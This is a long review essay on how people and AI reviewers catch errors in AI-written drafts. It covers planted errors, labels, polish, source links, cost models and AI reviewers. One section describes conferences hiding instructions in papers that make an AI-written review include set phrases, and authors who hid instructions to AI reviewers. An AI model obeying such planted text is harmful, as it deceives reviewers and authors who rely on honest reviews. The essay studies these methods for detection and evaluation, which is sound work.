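The difference in false alarms may be due to the targets. Anyone who looks directly at a T can usually tell that it isn't an L, so finding more Ts mainly depends on looking in the right places. The simulated tumours were discs with fuzzy edges among discs with sharp ones, and some were probably hard to classify even after a good look. Drafts contain both kinds of error. A misspelt drug name is clearly wrong once someone reads it, but doctors may disagree about whether a reply should have told the patient to come in today. If this explanation is right, planting errors should produce more false alarms when the errors involve judgement.

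All of these experiments used far more plants than an airport does. If an AI makes a real error in 1% of its drafts and a clinic plants errors in another 3%, reviewers would meet errors in about 4% of drafts. In most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled to measure the effect of rarity, the "rare" targets appeared in 2–5% of trials. So at a plant rate that is practical for a clinic, errors would still be rare enough for people to miss many of them. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when the difference in frequency was larger, which suggests that going from 1% to 4% would do little.

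Airport experience gives some reason to expect more. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. Knowing that someone is measuring your performance may help even when there are too few plants to change how common threats seem. But the airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways. Outside researchers can't easily check, because the United States treats its performance data as sensitive security information.

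### People get better at finding what was planted

Becker and colleagues then asked whether planting one kind of target would help people find another. In their second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os, and the reverse was true when all the planted letters were Os. When a letter made up only 20% of those planted, students got slightly better at finding it.

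An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students showed why. When most of the plants were Os, students first looked at the items that resembled Os, and this preference lasted for about 12 glances. When there was no target, they inspected 16.8 of the 24 items on average with plants and 16.5 without. So the plants changed which items students looked at first, but hardly changed how many they inspected. In the other three experiments, people took about 5–8% longer with plants to decide that there was no target, which may mean they searched a little more thoroughly.

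*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with similar results. People who were searching for any kind of tool found more of the rare tools when another tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

For AI drafts, this suggests that a clinic that plants only wrong doses may train its doctors to check only doses. The planted errors should include every kind that the clinic is seriously worried about, with more of the most harmful kinds. Even that may leave gaps, because a new version of the AI can make errors that nobody thought to plant. Becker and colleagues point out that planting varied items from one broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other items in it, but they did not test this. It is also not known whether reviewers see clinical errors as one category or many.

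Reviewers could also come to think that their only job is to find planted errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it has not added a threat. A doctor who queries a dose and then reads "this was not a planted error" might likewise assume the dose is correct. The message should therefore make clear that the query is still open. Airports partly guard against this problem with covert tests, which come with no such message. A clinic could partly guard against it by having someone check a sample of approved drafts for real errors that reviewers missed.

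### Feedback on plants and feedback on everything

Feedback after every trial worsens the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. A reviewer told "correct, no errors" after each of 97 good drafts would learn mainly that errors are rare.

Feedback on plants alone has the opposite emphasis, since every message is about an error that existed. In their fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues gave this feedback to about half of 81 students. Plants seemed to help both groups with the letter that made up 80% of the plants, but only the students with feedback also improved on the other letter. Without feedback, people never learn about the roughly 30% of plants they miss, so those plants can't change their idea of how common targets are.

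Some researchers have gone further and given false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were told they had missed targets on some trials that contained none. This made them more willing to report targets, and they found more of the real ones. In a mammogram task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to see cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit from false feedback. But telling doctors that they had missed diagnoses when they hadn't would be hard to defend, and they would stop believing the messages once they found out. With planted errors, reviewers can be told truthfully what they missed, because the errors really were in the draft.

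### No field trial yet

No field trial seems to have tested whether planted errors make people better at reviewing AI drafts in their ordinary work. The translation and radiology experiments used planted errors to measure how well people reviewed, but did not compare people who regularly encountered such errors with people who didn't.

A fair trial would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without regular planted errors. To compare the groups, researchers would also need to give both a small number of test errors without feedback, including some of kinds that never appear among the regular plants. If the reviewers who worked with regular plants caught more of these unfamiliar errors too, the plants would have improved their reading in general. If they caught more of only the familiar kinds, the plants would mostly have taught them which errors to look for.

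### Showing people failures before they start

Another idea is to let people experience an automated system's failures during training, before they depend on it. A warning alone may not be enough, since one didn't stop the medical students in Lyell's study from following faulty prescribing alerts.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing an AI's errors affects people's willingness to use it. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten diagrams that an AI tool had made from written instructions. One, three or five of the ten were wrong, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram.

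| Errors seen | Average bid | Expected reward at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

(The last column is the reward multiplied by the tool's success rate.) People who had seen more errors bid less, as the researchers expected, but the bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20. This doesn't prove that people paid too little attention to the errors, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. Whether the errors were on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected errors on simple ones to put people off more.

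The experiment measured whether people would use the tool and never required them to check its work. Someone who has seen an AI fail might read its drafts more carefully, but might also ignore its good advice, as radiologists often do. Training should therefore include both correct and incorrect drafts, and score people on both. The errors should resemble those the real system makes, so that people learn which parts to distrust instead of distrusting everything equally.

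The same result matters for errors planted during ordinary work, because reviewers who mistake them for the AI's own errors will think the AI is worse than it is. The effect would probably be small at 3 planted errors in 100, because the bids changed little between one error in ten and three in ten. Revealing each planted error after the reviewer's decision should reduce the effect further.

### Time and false alarms

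Planted errors add some work even when everything goes well. If 3% of drafts contain one and the reviewer reads each of those drafts twice, reviewing takes about 3% longer, plus the time to read the feedback. Writing realistic plants and checking that they are wrong may take more work than that, because it requires an expert. At the rate in Becker's first experiment, one plant for every five ordinary drafts, the second readings alone would add about 20% to reviewing time.

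Planting errors in some drafts may also slow people down on the drafts without them. In the first experiment of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people reading in pairs took 13.5 seconds on average to decide that an image contained no target. With plants, they took 22.8 seconds. Some of the extra time may have gone into a better search, but sensitivity (d′) did not clearly improve.

More suspicious reviewers catch more errors but also flag more sound passages. That may be worthwhile for replies about chest pain but not for appointment reminders. An organisation that starts planting errors should track how many correct passages reviewers change, because reviewers will catch more of the planted errors whether they are reading more carefully or are only more suspicious.

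The time could instead go to a second reviewer, and the comparison with paired readers suggests that this may work about as well. But planted errors also provide a measurement. An organisation that only wants the measurement can plant fewer errors, spread across all its reviewers.

### Hidden prompts at two conferences

Planted errors can also damage trust between reviewers and the people who plant them. Two machine-learning conferences learned about this risk in 2026, when they hid instructions in the papers they sent out for peer review. They wanted to catch reviewers who had broken the rules by giving papers to an AI. Their aim was different, but the method was similar because reviewers received altered documents without knowing which parts had been altered or why.

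Journal Metrics, a website for researchers, describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught reviewers who used AI. The organisers added an instruction to every paper that people would not see but an AI would process. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A review written without AI was therefore very unlikely to contain both, and the organisers estimated the chance of any false accusation at about 1 in 10,000. They caught 506 reviewers, all of whom had explicitly agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers over the violations.

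In tests, the trick worked more than 80% of the time with most AI models. By the logic of error seeding, if 506 offenders were caught at a hit rate of 80%, there would be about 630 in total. There could easily have been more, because a reviewer who rewrote the AI's text might have removed the phrases without recognising them.

The other conference, NeurIPS, used a similar method and had more problems. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover with eight papers to review, saw some of the hidden text when he converted a paper into a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there to get a favourable review from an AI, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion about it on Reddit.

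The mistake was reasonable, because in 2025 Zhicheng Lin had found 18 papers in which authors really had hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The NeurIPS organisers say they replied to every reviewer who noticed the prompts and told them not to penalise the papers. But that can't help authors if a reviewer draws the same conclusion as Auer and gives a low score without contacting the organisers. Auer thinks more papers may have been rejected for this reason.

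He also objects to the method, writing, "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey who found the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers, called it a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replies that hidden prompts are feasible and that researchers, tired of reviews copied from an AI, gave them "overwhelming support". Both views could be right, since authors who receive careless reviews have good reason to welcome hidden prompts, while careful reviewers may resent them.

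The hidden prompts don't show whether planted errors would make reviewers read more carefully. A reviewer can pass the test by skimming a paper and writing three vague paragraphs without AI, and may fail it after reading closely if an AI writes up the comments. But Auer's case shows what can go wrong when a careful reader finds planted text and can't tell who put it there. The NeurIPS organisers would not discuss the prompts in detail because they feared this would make the prompts less effective.

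Planted errors don't need that much secrecy. The airport screeners knew that software was testing them, and the students in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* caught more targets even though the researchers had told them about the plants. Reviewers only have to be unsure which drafts contain a planted error. An organisation can tell them in advance that it plants errors, reveal each one immediately after the reviewer's decision, and give them someone to ask when a draft looks strange. It can also promise not to discipline anyone over a handful of misses, since each person sees too few planted errors for that to be fair.

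## Which features of the draft itself make people check it?

Changing the draft so that people read it more critically would take less work than planting errors, which an expert has to write and software has to remove. Designers can add uncertainty marks, make the draft look less finished, say that an AI wrote it, link its claims to their sources, or add questions and counterarguments. In the experiments so far, replacing a single recommendation with arguments for and against several options had the largest effect, and saying that an AI wrote the text had little or none.

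### Polish

In 2026 Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, tested whether polished AI prose makes flaws harder to notice. It gave 903 knowledge workers a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It described a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests. One group read a rough version, another read a version polished by AI, and a third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

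Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough one to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. Atlassian doesn't say whether these are relative figures or percentage points. If half the readers of the rough version flagged the first flaw, the share for the polished version would be 39% if the figure is relative, or 28% if it is in percentage points.

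Atlassian's explanation is that readers take rough edges as a sign that a draft needs careful review, whereas polish makes it look finished. But people spent 62% longer on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so they weren't skimming. Those figures imply that the polished version was between 12% and 24% longer, depending on how Atlassian measured reading speed. The flaws may have been harder to find among more words and business jargon. In that case, it would help more to ask the AI for a short, plain draft than for a rough-looking one.

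The label reduced the share of readers who thought the proposal was close to final from 37% to 21%, and made readers as willing to criticise it as they were the rough version. Atlassian concludes that the label almost cancels the effect of polish. However, it does not report how many flaws the labelled group found, and readers can be willing to criticise a draft without noticing what is wrong with it. The request for feedback may also have had as much effect as the label. An "early draft" label also makes no sense on a medical report that is waiting for a signature.

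Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. It covers 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude during one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced a document, program or other finished item. Users in those conversations gave more instructions than users in the other conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

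Perhaps people stop asking questions when the work looks done. Anthropic also offers less worrying explanations, such as users testing a program or checking a document outside the chat. It compared conversations with and without a finished item, and these differ in much more than polish.

There is better evidence that smooth writing reduces editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of published papers for an imaginary conference. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some received the original abstract, and others received one written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Those who weren't told the source changed an average of 310 characters in the human abstracts and 245 in the AI ones. Participants found the AI abstracts slightly easier to read, and the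 more readable they found an abstract, the less they changed. Participants with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI's text more heavily.

### Saying that an AI wrote it

Hazra and colleagues told other participants whether a person or an AI had written the abstract. Those who knew that an AI had written theirs changed 210 characters, compared with 245 for those who didn't know. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the label made people edit more. Knowing that a person had written the abstract also reduced editing, from 310 characters to 248.

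The number of characters changed is a poor measure of critical reading, because restoring a missing "not" changes only a few. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI abstracts whose editors knew that AI had written them and 71% of those whose editors didn't. That difference could be chance, but it would fit with the editors who knew making fewer and better changes.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured how well 1,339 Greek teachers corrected a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too generous in the other, where one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and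 others that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had made it. The paper reports a 22% increase, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers. The plain averages differ by 14%. For generous grades, the AI label made no reliable difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

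The suggested grade seems to have mattered far more than the label. It was three points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade, with the right answers ticked in front of them. When the suggestion was harsh, the AI label added 0.2 or 0.3 points to that gap. Some of the gap may be disagreement about what the work deserved, since no group graded it without a suggestion.

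Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. That explanation doesn't fit well with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. But the teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been trying to justify their grading. The effect appeared mainly among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers. These group differences are uncertain, but an organisation shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic users of AI will be its best reviewers.

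Labels don't seem to make general readers more sceptical either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't change how much the argument moved their opinion or how accurate they thought it was. On average, the arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points.

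The programmers in Khojah's eye-tracking experiment spent longer on code labeled as AI-generated, but the label came with a prompt they could compare the code with. Reviewers mostly know already that AI-written text may contain mistakes, and a label alone doesn't help them work out where to look.

### Links from claims to sources

A link does tell the reviewer where to look, which might reduce overreliance by making the draft easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make the answer much easier to verify. In their five experiments with 731 people, overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the AI's explanation were, and on how much money was at stake.

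On this account, a reviewer checks a claim when

p × L > c

where p is how likely the reviewer thinks an error is, L is the loss from missing it and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a doctor thinks 2% of claims are wrong, and a missed error costs an hour of work to put right. A check is then worth 72 seconds of the doctor's time. Finding the right page of a guideline takes three minutes, so the doctor doesn't bother. With a link the check takes 20 seconds and becomes worthwhile.

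But a link also makes a claim look well supported. If the link lowers the doctor's estimate of p from 2% to 0.5%, checking is worth only 18 seconds, and the doctor skips it again. A link can therefore make checking more or less likely, depending on whether it reduces the time checking takes by a larger proportion than it reduces the doctor's estimate of p.

In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that people validated AI text about 20% faster with SymGen, a tool that links parts of the text to the data table cells they came from. This is useful if people checked as carefully as before, but speed alone can't show that they did, because someone who trusts the links will also finish sooner. And if the AI takes a number from the wrong cell, such as last year's sales, the text will still match the linked cell, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

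Supporting evidence can also make people trust wrong answers. In the *HoT* experiment, highlighted supporting facts tended to make students believe an answer whether or not it was right. In another experiment, physicians were much less likely to resist a language model's wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation.

People also don't check references when they have no particular reason to suspect them. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University who leads a team developing AI for healthcare, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of scientific papers. One tool inserted a reference to a source that didn't exist, and Topaz found out only when the journal asked about it a few weeks after submission. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he said. Looking up the reference would have exposed the error, but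 few people would expect a grammar check to add a source.

Software can check that a reference exists. It can also print the relevant passage next to the claim, so that checking takes less effort than it would with a link. To test whether these features make reviewers more critical, researchers could give them drafts in which some of the linked passages contradict the claims, then compare how many of those claims they catch with and without the links. Even perfect links would not help reviewers notice omissions, such as a warning that the AI left out, because a link can only be attached to something the draft says.

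### Questions about the AI's assumptions

Questions can draw attention to a draft's assumptions, including unstated ones. In the study of AI plans mentioned earlier, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

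After a first look at the plan, one group chose a step and said what the AI might have assumed when choosing it. They could pick an answer from a list or write their own. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

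People who answered the assumption question accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no question. The experiment therefore supports the assumption question over the what-if question more strongly than it supports either question over no question.

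The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, conflicts with the raw results. The four groups rank in exactly the reverse order, and the faulty drafts appear easier to judge than the sound ones, not harder. In this analysis, the assumption question cuts the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question. The researchers' model may have been predicting inaccurate feedback by mistake. In that case, the question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback, and the evidence for it is stronger than the paper claims. But the question may have done harm if the model was set up correctly.

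According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumption question, but the difference in their ratings was not significant. The ratings do show that people found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, but the pair did not significantly reduce the acceptance of faulty work. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each question, and six preferred the assumption question while four preferred the what-if question. As with the translators' opinions of marks, a designer who relied on the ratings alone could easily choose the wrong version.

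One interviewee had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumption question sent them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source document. The what-if question asks people to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences, and one interviewee called this "more mental work than I expected". GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions for each step, with possible answers, but the what-if questions came from a template, so a what-if question written for the particular plan might have done better.

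Questions about a draft's assumptions seem promising for catching omissions that marks and links can't show. The draft reply to the 32-year-old with nausea relied on the assumption that her medication was the cause. A doctor who had to name that assumption would have a good chance of thinking of pregnancy. Nobody has tested this on medical replies, though, and reviewers who answer the same question on every draft might soon do it without thinking.

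### Leaving out part of the explanation

People can read an AI's explanation as passively as its answer. A partial explanation leaves something out, so readers have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts, which is closer to reviewing a draft. The AI's suggestion came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

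Both tasks suit the method because people could complete the explanation themselves, using the network on the screen or their knowledge of the language. A doctor who reads half of the reasoning behind a dose may be unable to work out the rest. Doctors could also reasonably object to software that hides evidence from them. The method looks safer for teaching, or for documents where the reviewer has everything needed to finish the argument.

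### The case for and against

Partial explanations still concern only the answer the AI chose. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller makes this objection to cognitive forcing methods in general, including those that withhold the recommendation at first. These methods make people think about the machine's decision but give them little help with the alternatives. Miller proposes that the AI instead present the evidence for and against several options and leave the choice to the person.

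In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal posts and explain why they are illegal. Participants went through a mock social media feed with two illegal posts and chose the provision of German law that each post broke. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short explanation. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. The AI's output was right for one post and wrong for the other.

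| Result | One recommendation | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

The gain of 28 percentage points is large, and chance can't plausibly explain it, but chance could explain the loss of about 5 points when the AI was right. If that loss is real, the trade-off is the same as with the forcing designs in the meal experiment, and the for-and-against version gives more right answers overall only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time.

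It is less clear that the arguments helped. When the AI was wrong, the researchers gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments, while many of the others had only minimal or placeholder text. Three quarters of people still chose correctly, perhaps because no answer was highlighted and they had to read the post and decide for themselves. The reasons they wrote in their reports are consistent with this, since those reasons were no better than the ones from people who had one recommendation or no AI. The group without AI could help settle this, but the paper's main analysis of accuracy leaves that group out.

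The advantage was largest when the AI's wrong provision was plausible. It was much smaller when the provision had nothing to do with the post, because people noticed those errors more easily anyway. This is encouraging, since reviewers of AI drafts tend to miss plausible errors.

A draft reply to a patient could use the same format. For the child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, the AI could list a stomach virus and ketoacidosis, with the symptoms for and against each, and write the full reply only after the doctor chooses. The lists in the experiment always included the right provision, but an AI that misses a diagnosis will also leave it off the list. An empty line for the doctor's own suggestion would at least be a reminder that the list may be incomplete.

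Sekwenz and colleagues suggest limiting the extra time by keeping this for-and-against format for uncertain or risky cases, such as when the model's confidence is low. But confident errors, such as outdated vaccination advice, would still reach the reviewer as a single recommendation. A clinic could reduce this problem by also choosing cases by topic, so that any message about chest pain or a sick child gets the for-and-against version however confident the AI is.

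## When is close review worth its cost, and can an AI share it?

A clinic that reserves its slower format for messages about chest pain spends doctors' time where an error would do the most harm. To apply the same idea to other drafts, an organisation has to compare the writing time a draft saves with the time it takes to check and the harm from errors that reviewers miss.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use an AI to write a one-page brief on three companies' accounts, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes than the first but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief, and whoever discovers them may need much longer than that to sort out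 the consequences.

### Pricing an error in minutes

Lijo proposes measuring the time people take with and without AI, and having an independent auditor count the errors left in the finished work in both cases. If the AI makes people faster but less accurate, dividing one difference by the other gives a break-even cost:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with (18/0.03 = 600 minutes).

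Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, consultants took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60% were right. The AI was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without it.

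Checking also limits how much time even a perfect draft can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If every draft were right and the expert still reviewed each one, a task would take 113.5 minutes instead of 404, which is 3.6 times as fast. If the expert reviewed every draft and then redid the 61% that graders did not prefer to an expert's own work, the work would be only 1.12 times as fast.

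### How much checking pays

Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. Suppose a draft contains one serious error with probability q, and otherwise none. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error that escapes costs c minutes later on.

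Each further minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error, because the reviewer has already found most of the errors there were to find. Checking stops being worthwhile when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

q† = κ/(c − R)

A reviewer who knows the true error rate should therefore check for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, or not at all if q is already below q†.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The threshold q† is then 5/590, or 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to an AI that is wrong in 10% or 1% of its drafts. The total time includes checking, repairs and the time later wasted by missed errors.

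| True error rate | Rate the reviewer assumes | Checking per draft | Errors that escape per 100 drafts | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85 | 18 min |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85 | 6 min |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5 | 52 min |
| 1% | 10% | 12.3 min | 0.08 | 13 min |

The model predicts, in the top two rows, that an AI that makes a tenth as many errors saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors get through because a sensible reviewer checks less. The finished work improves only when the error rate falls below the threshold. The model also predicts that checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so an improvement from 10% to 1% saves as much time as one from 1% to 0.1%, as long as checking is still worthwhile.

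In the third row, the reviewer thinks the drafts are ten times better than they are. They finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner than a reviewer who knows the true error rate, but let through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake, in the last row, loses only seven minutes. Lijo concludes that it is safer to be too suspicious than too trusting. But the model leaves out false alarms, and more suspicious people raised more of them in some of the planted-error experiments, so excess suspicion is probably worse than the model shows.

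Making errors easier to find shortens checking time and reduces the number of errors reviewers miss. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5 and the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and reviewers miss half as many errors. This is a reason to provide links to sources and tests, as long as they don't also make reviewers more trusting.

The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that the logarithmic rule fails with other curves. The prediction about over-trust holds for any curve. A reviewer who believes errors are rarer should spend no more time checking than before, and so will catch no more of them.

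### An AI reviewer told that errors were rare

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs containing nine figures from companies' quarterly reports. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief.

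When Lijo fixed the number of lookups at 0, 1, 3 and 9, the reviewer caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors, with 25 faulty briefs at each level. With a single lookup, the reviewer caught far more errors than one random check in nine would suggest, partly because it picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would predict.

In the next test, the reviewer chose how much to check. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The reviewer was told the true error rate and checked more when it was higher, but 96% of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in every review. The reviewer often wrote out the time comparison before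 deciding, so this test mostly shows that it can follow the arithmetic in its instructions.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong, when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it made none in 29 of its 40 reviews. It passed nine of the 12 faulty briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, for each brief the false figure saved about 21 minutes of checking but added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors.

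Warning the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. But whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. So an organisation that wants an AI reviewer to check every figure should probably require the lookups rather than warn it to be careful.

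Review can also be a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the review corrected nothing.

### AI reviewers defer to other tools

An AI reviewer often receives reports from other software, and these can mislead it much as an AI draft can mislead a person. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven versions of AI models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, with notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis program. Some notes wrongly reported that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing.

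False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same lines. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised it for two of the models. The answers suggest this is because a model told that a check was missing usually looked for it and found it, while a model told that the check was present often moved on. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

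When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so the problem was mostly that it hadn't been checking the claims.

Having the model commit to a verdict before it saw the notes raised accuracy by about 5 points when the notes were true. It did little against false assurances, where accuracy rose by 5 points, compared with 13 when a separate step checked each claim and told the model which ones the code contradicted. When Liu and Gao then tried the separate step on new code, it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

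Instructions were again unreliable. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking initially produced a gain of 18 points, but on other code the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant.

The experiment covered only short pieces of code, but the same thing could happen to an AI reviewing a draft that comes with a note such as "all figures match the source". A pipeline of several AIs should verify such a note in a separate step.

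### Do AI reviewers find more errors than people?

A year ago, the best models still missed most serious errors in research papers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had AI models plant 713 errors in papers from a machine-learning conference, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. The best, GPT-5, included the right passage in its first three guesses 19% of the time and in its first ten 39%.

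Newer models have done far better on a different test. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that researchers gave 15 models reports of clinical trials containing 14 kinds of methodological error. The models caught between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, and each review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 caught the most. Human reviewers caught about 27%.

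The human figure comes from an earlier experiment with 607 reviewers. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what seems to be the same experiment, in which reviewers found an average of three of nine significant errors, and nearly a quarter found one or none. The researchers also used trials published in 2026, with the same kinds of error, because models might have memorised the older reports. Two AI models from the company that makes Opus 5.5 scored the reviews against a fixed answer key.

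None of this is enough to explain so large a gap. But Гоменюк gives no false-alarm rate, and a model that flags everything would also catch most planted errors. The two sets of scores also measure different skills, because the 14 kinds of error are familiar ones, while each error in FLAWS was specific to its paper.

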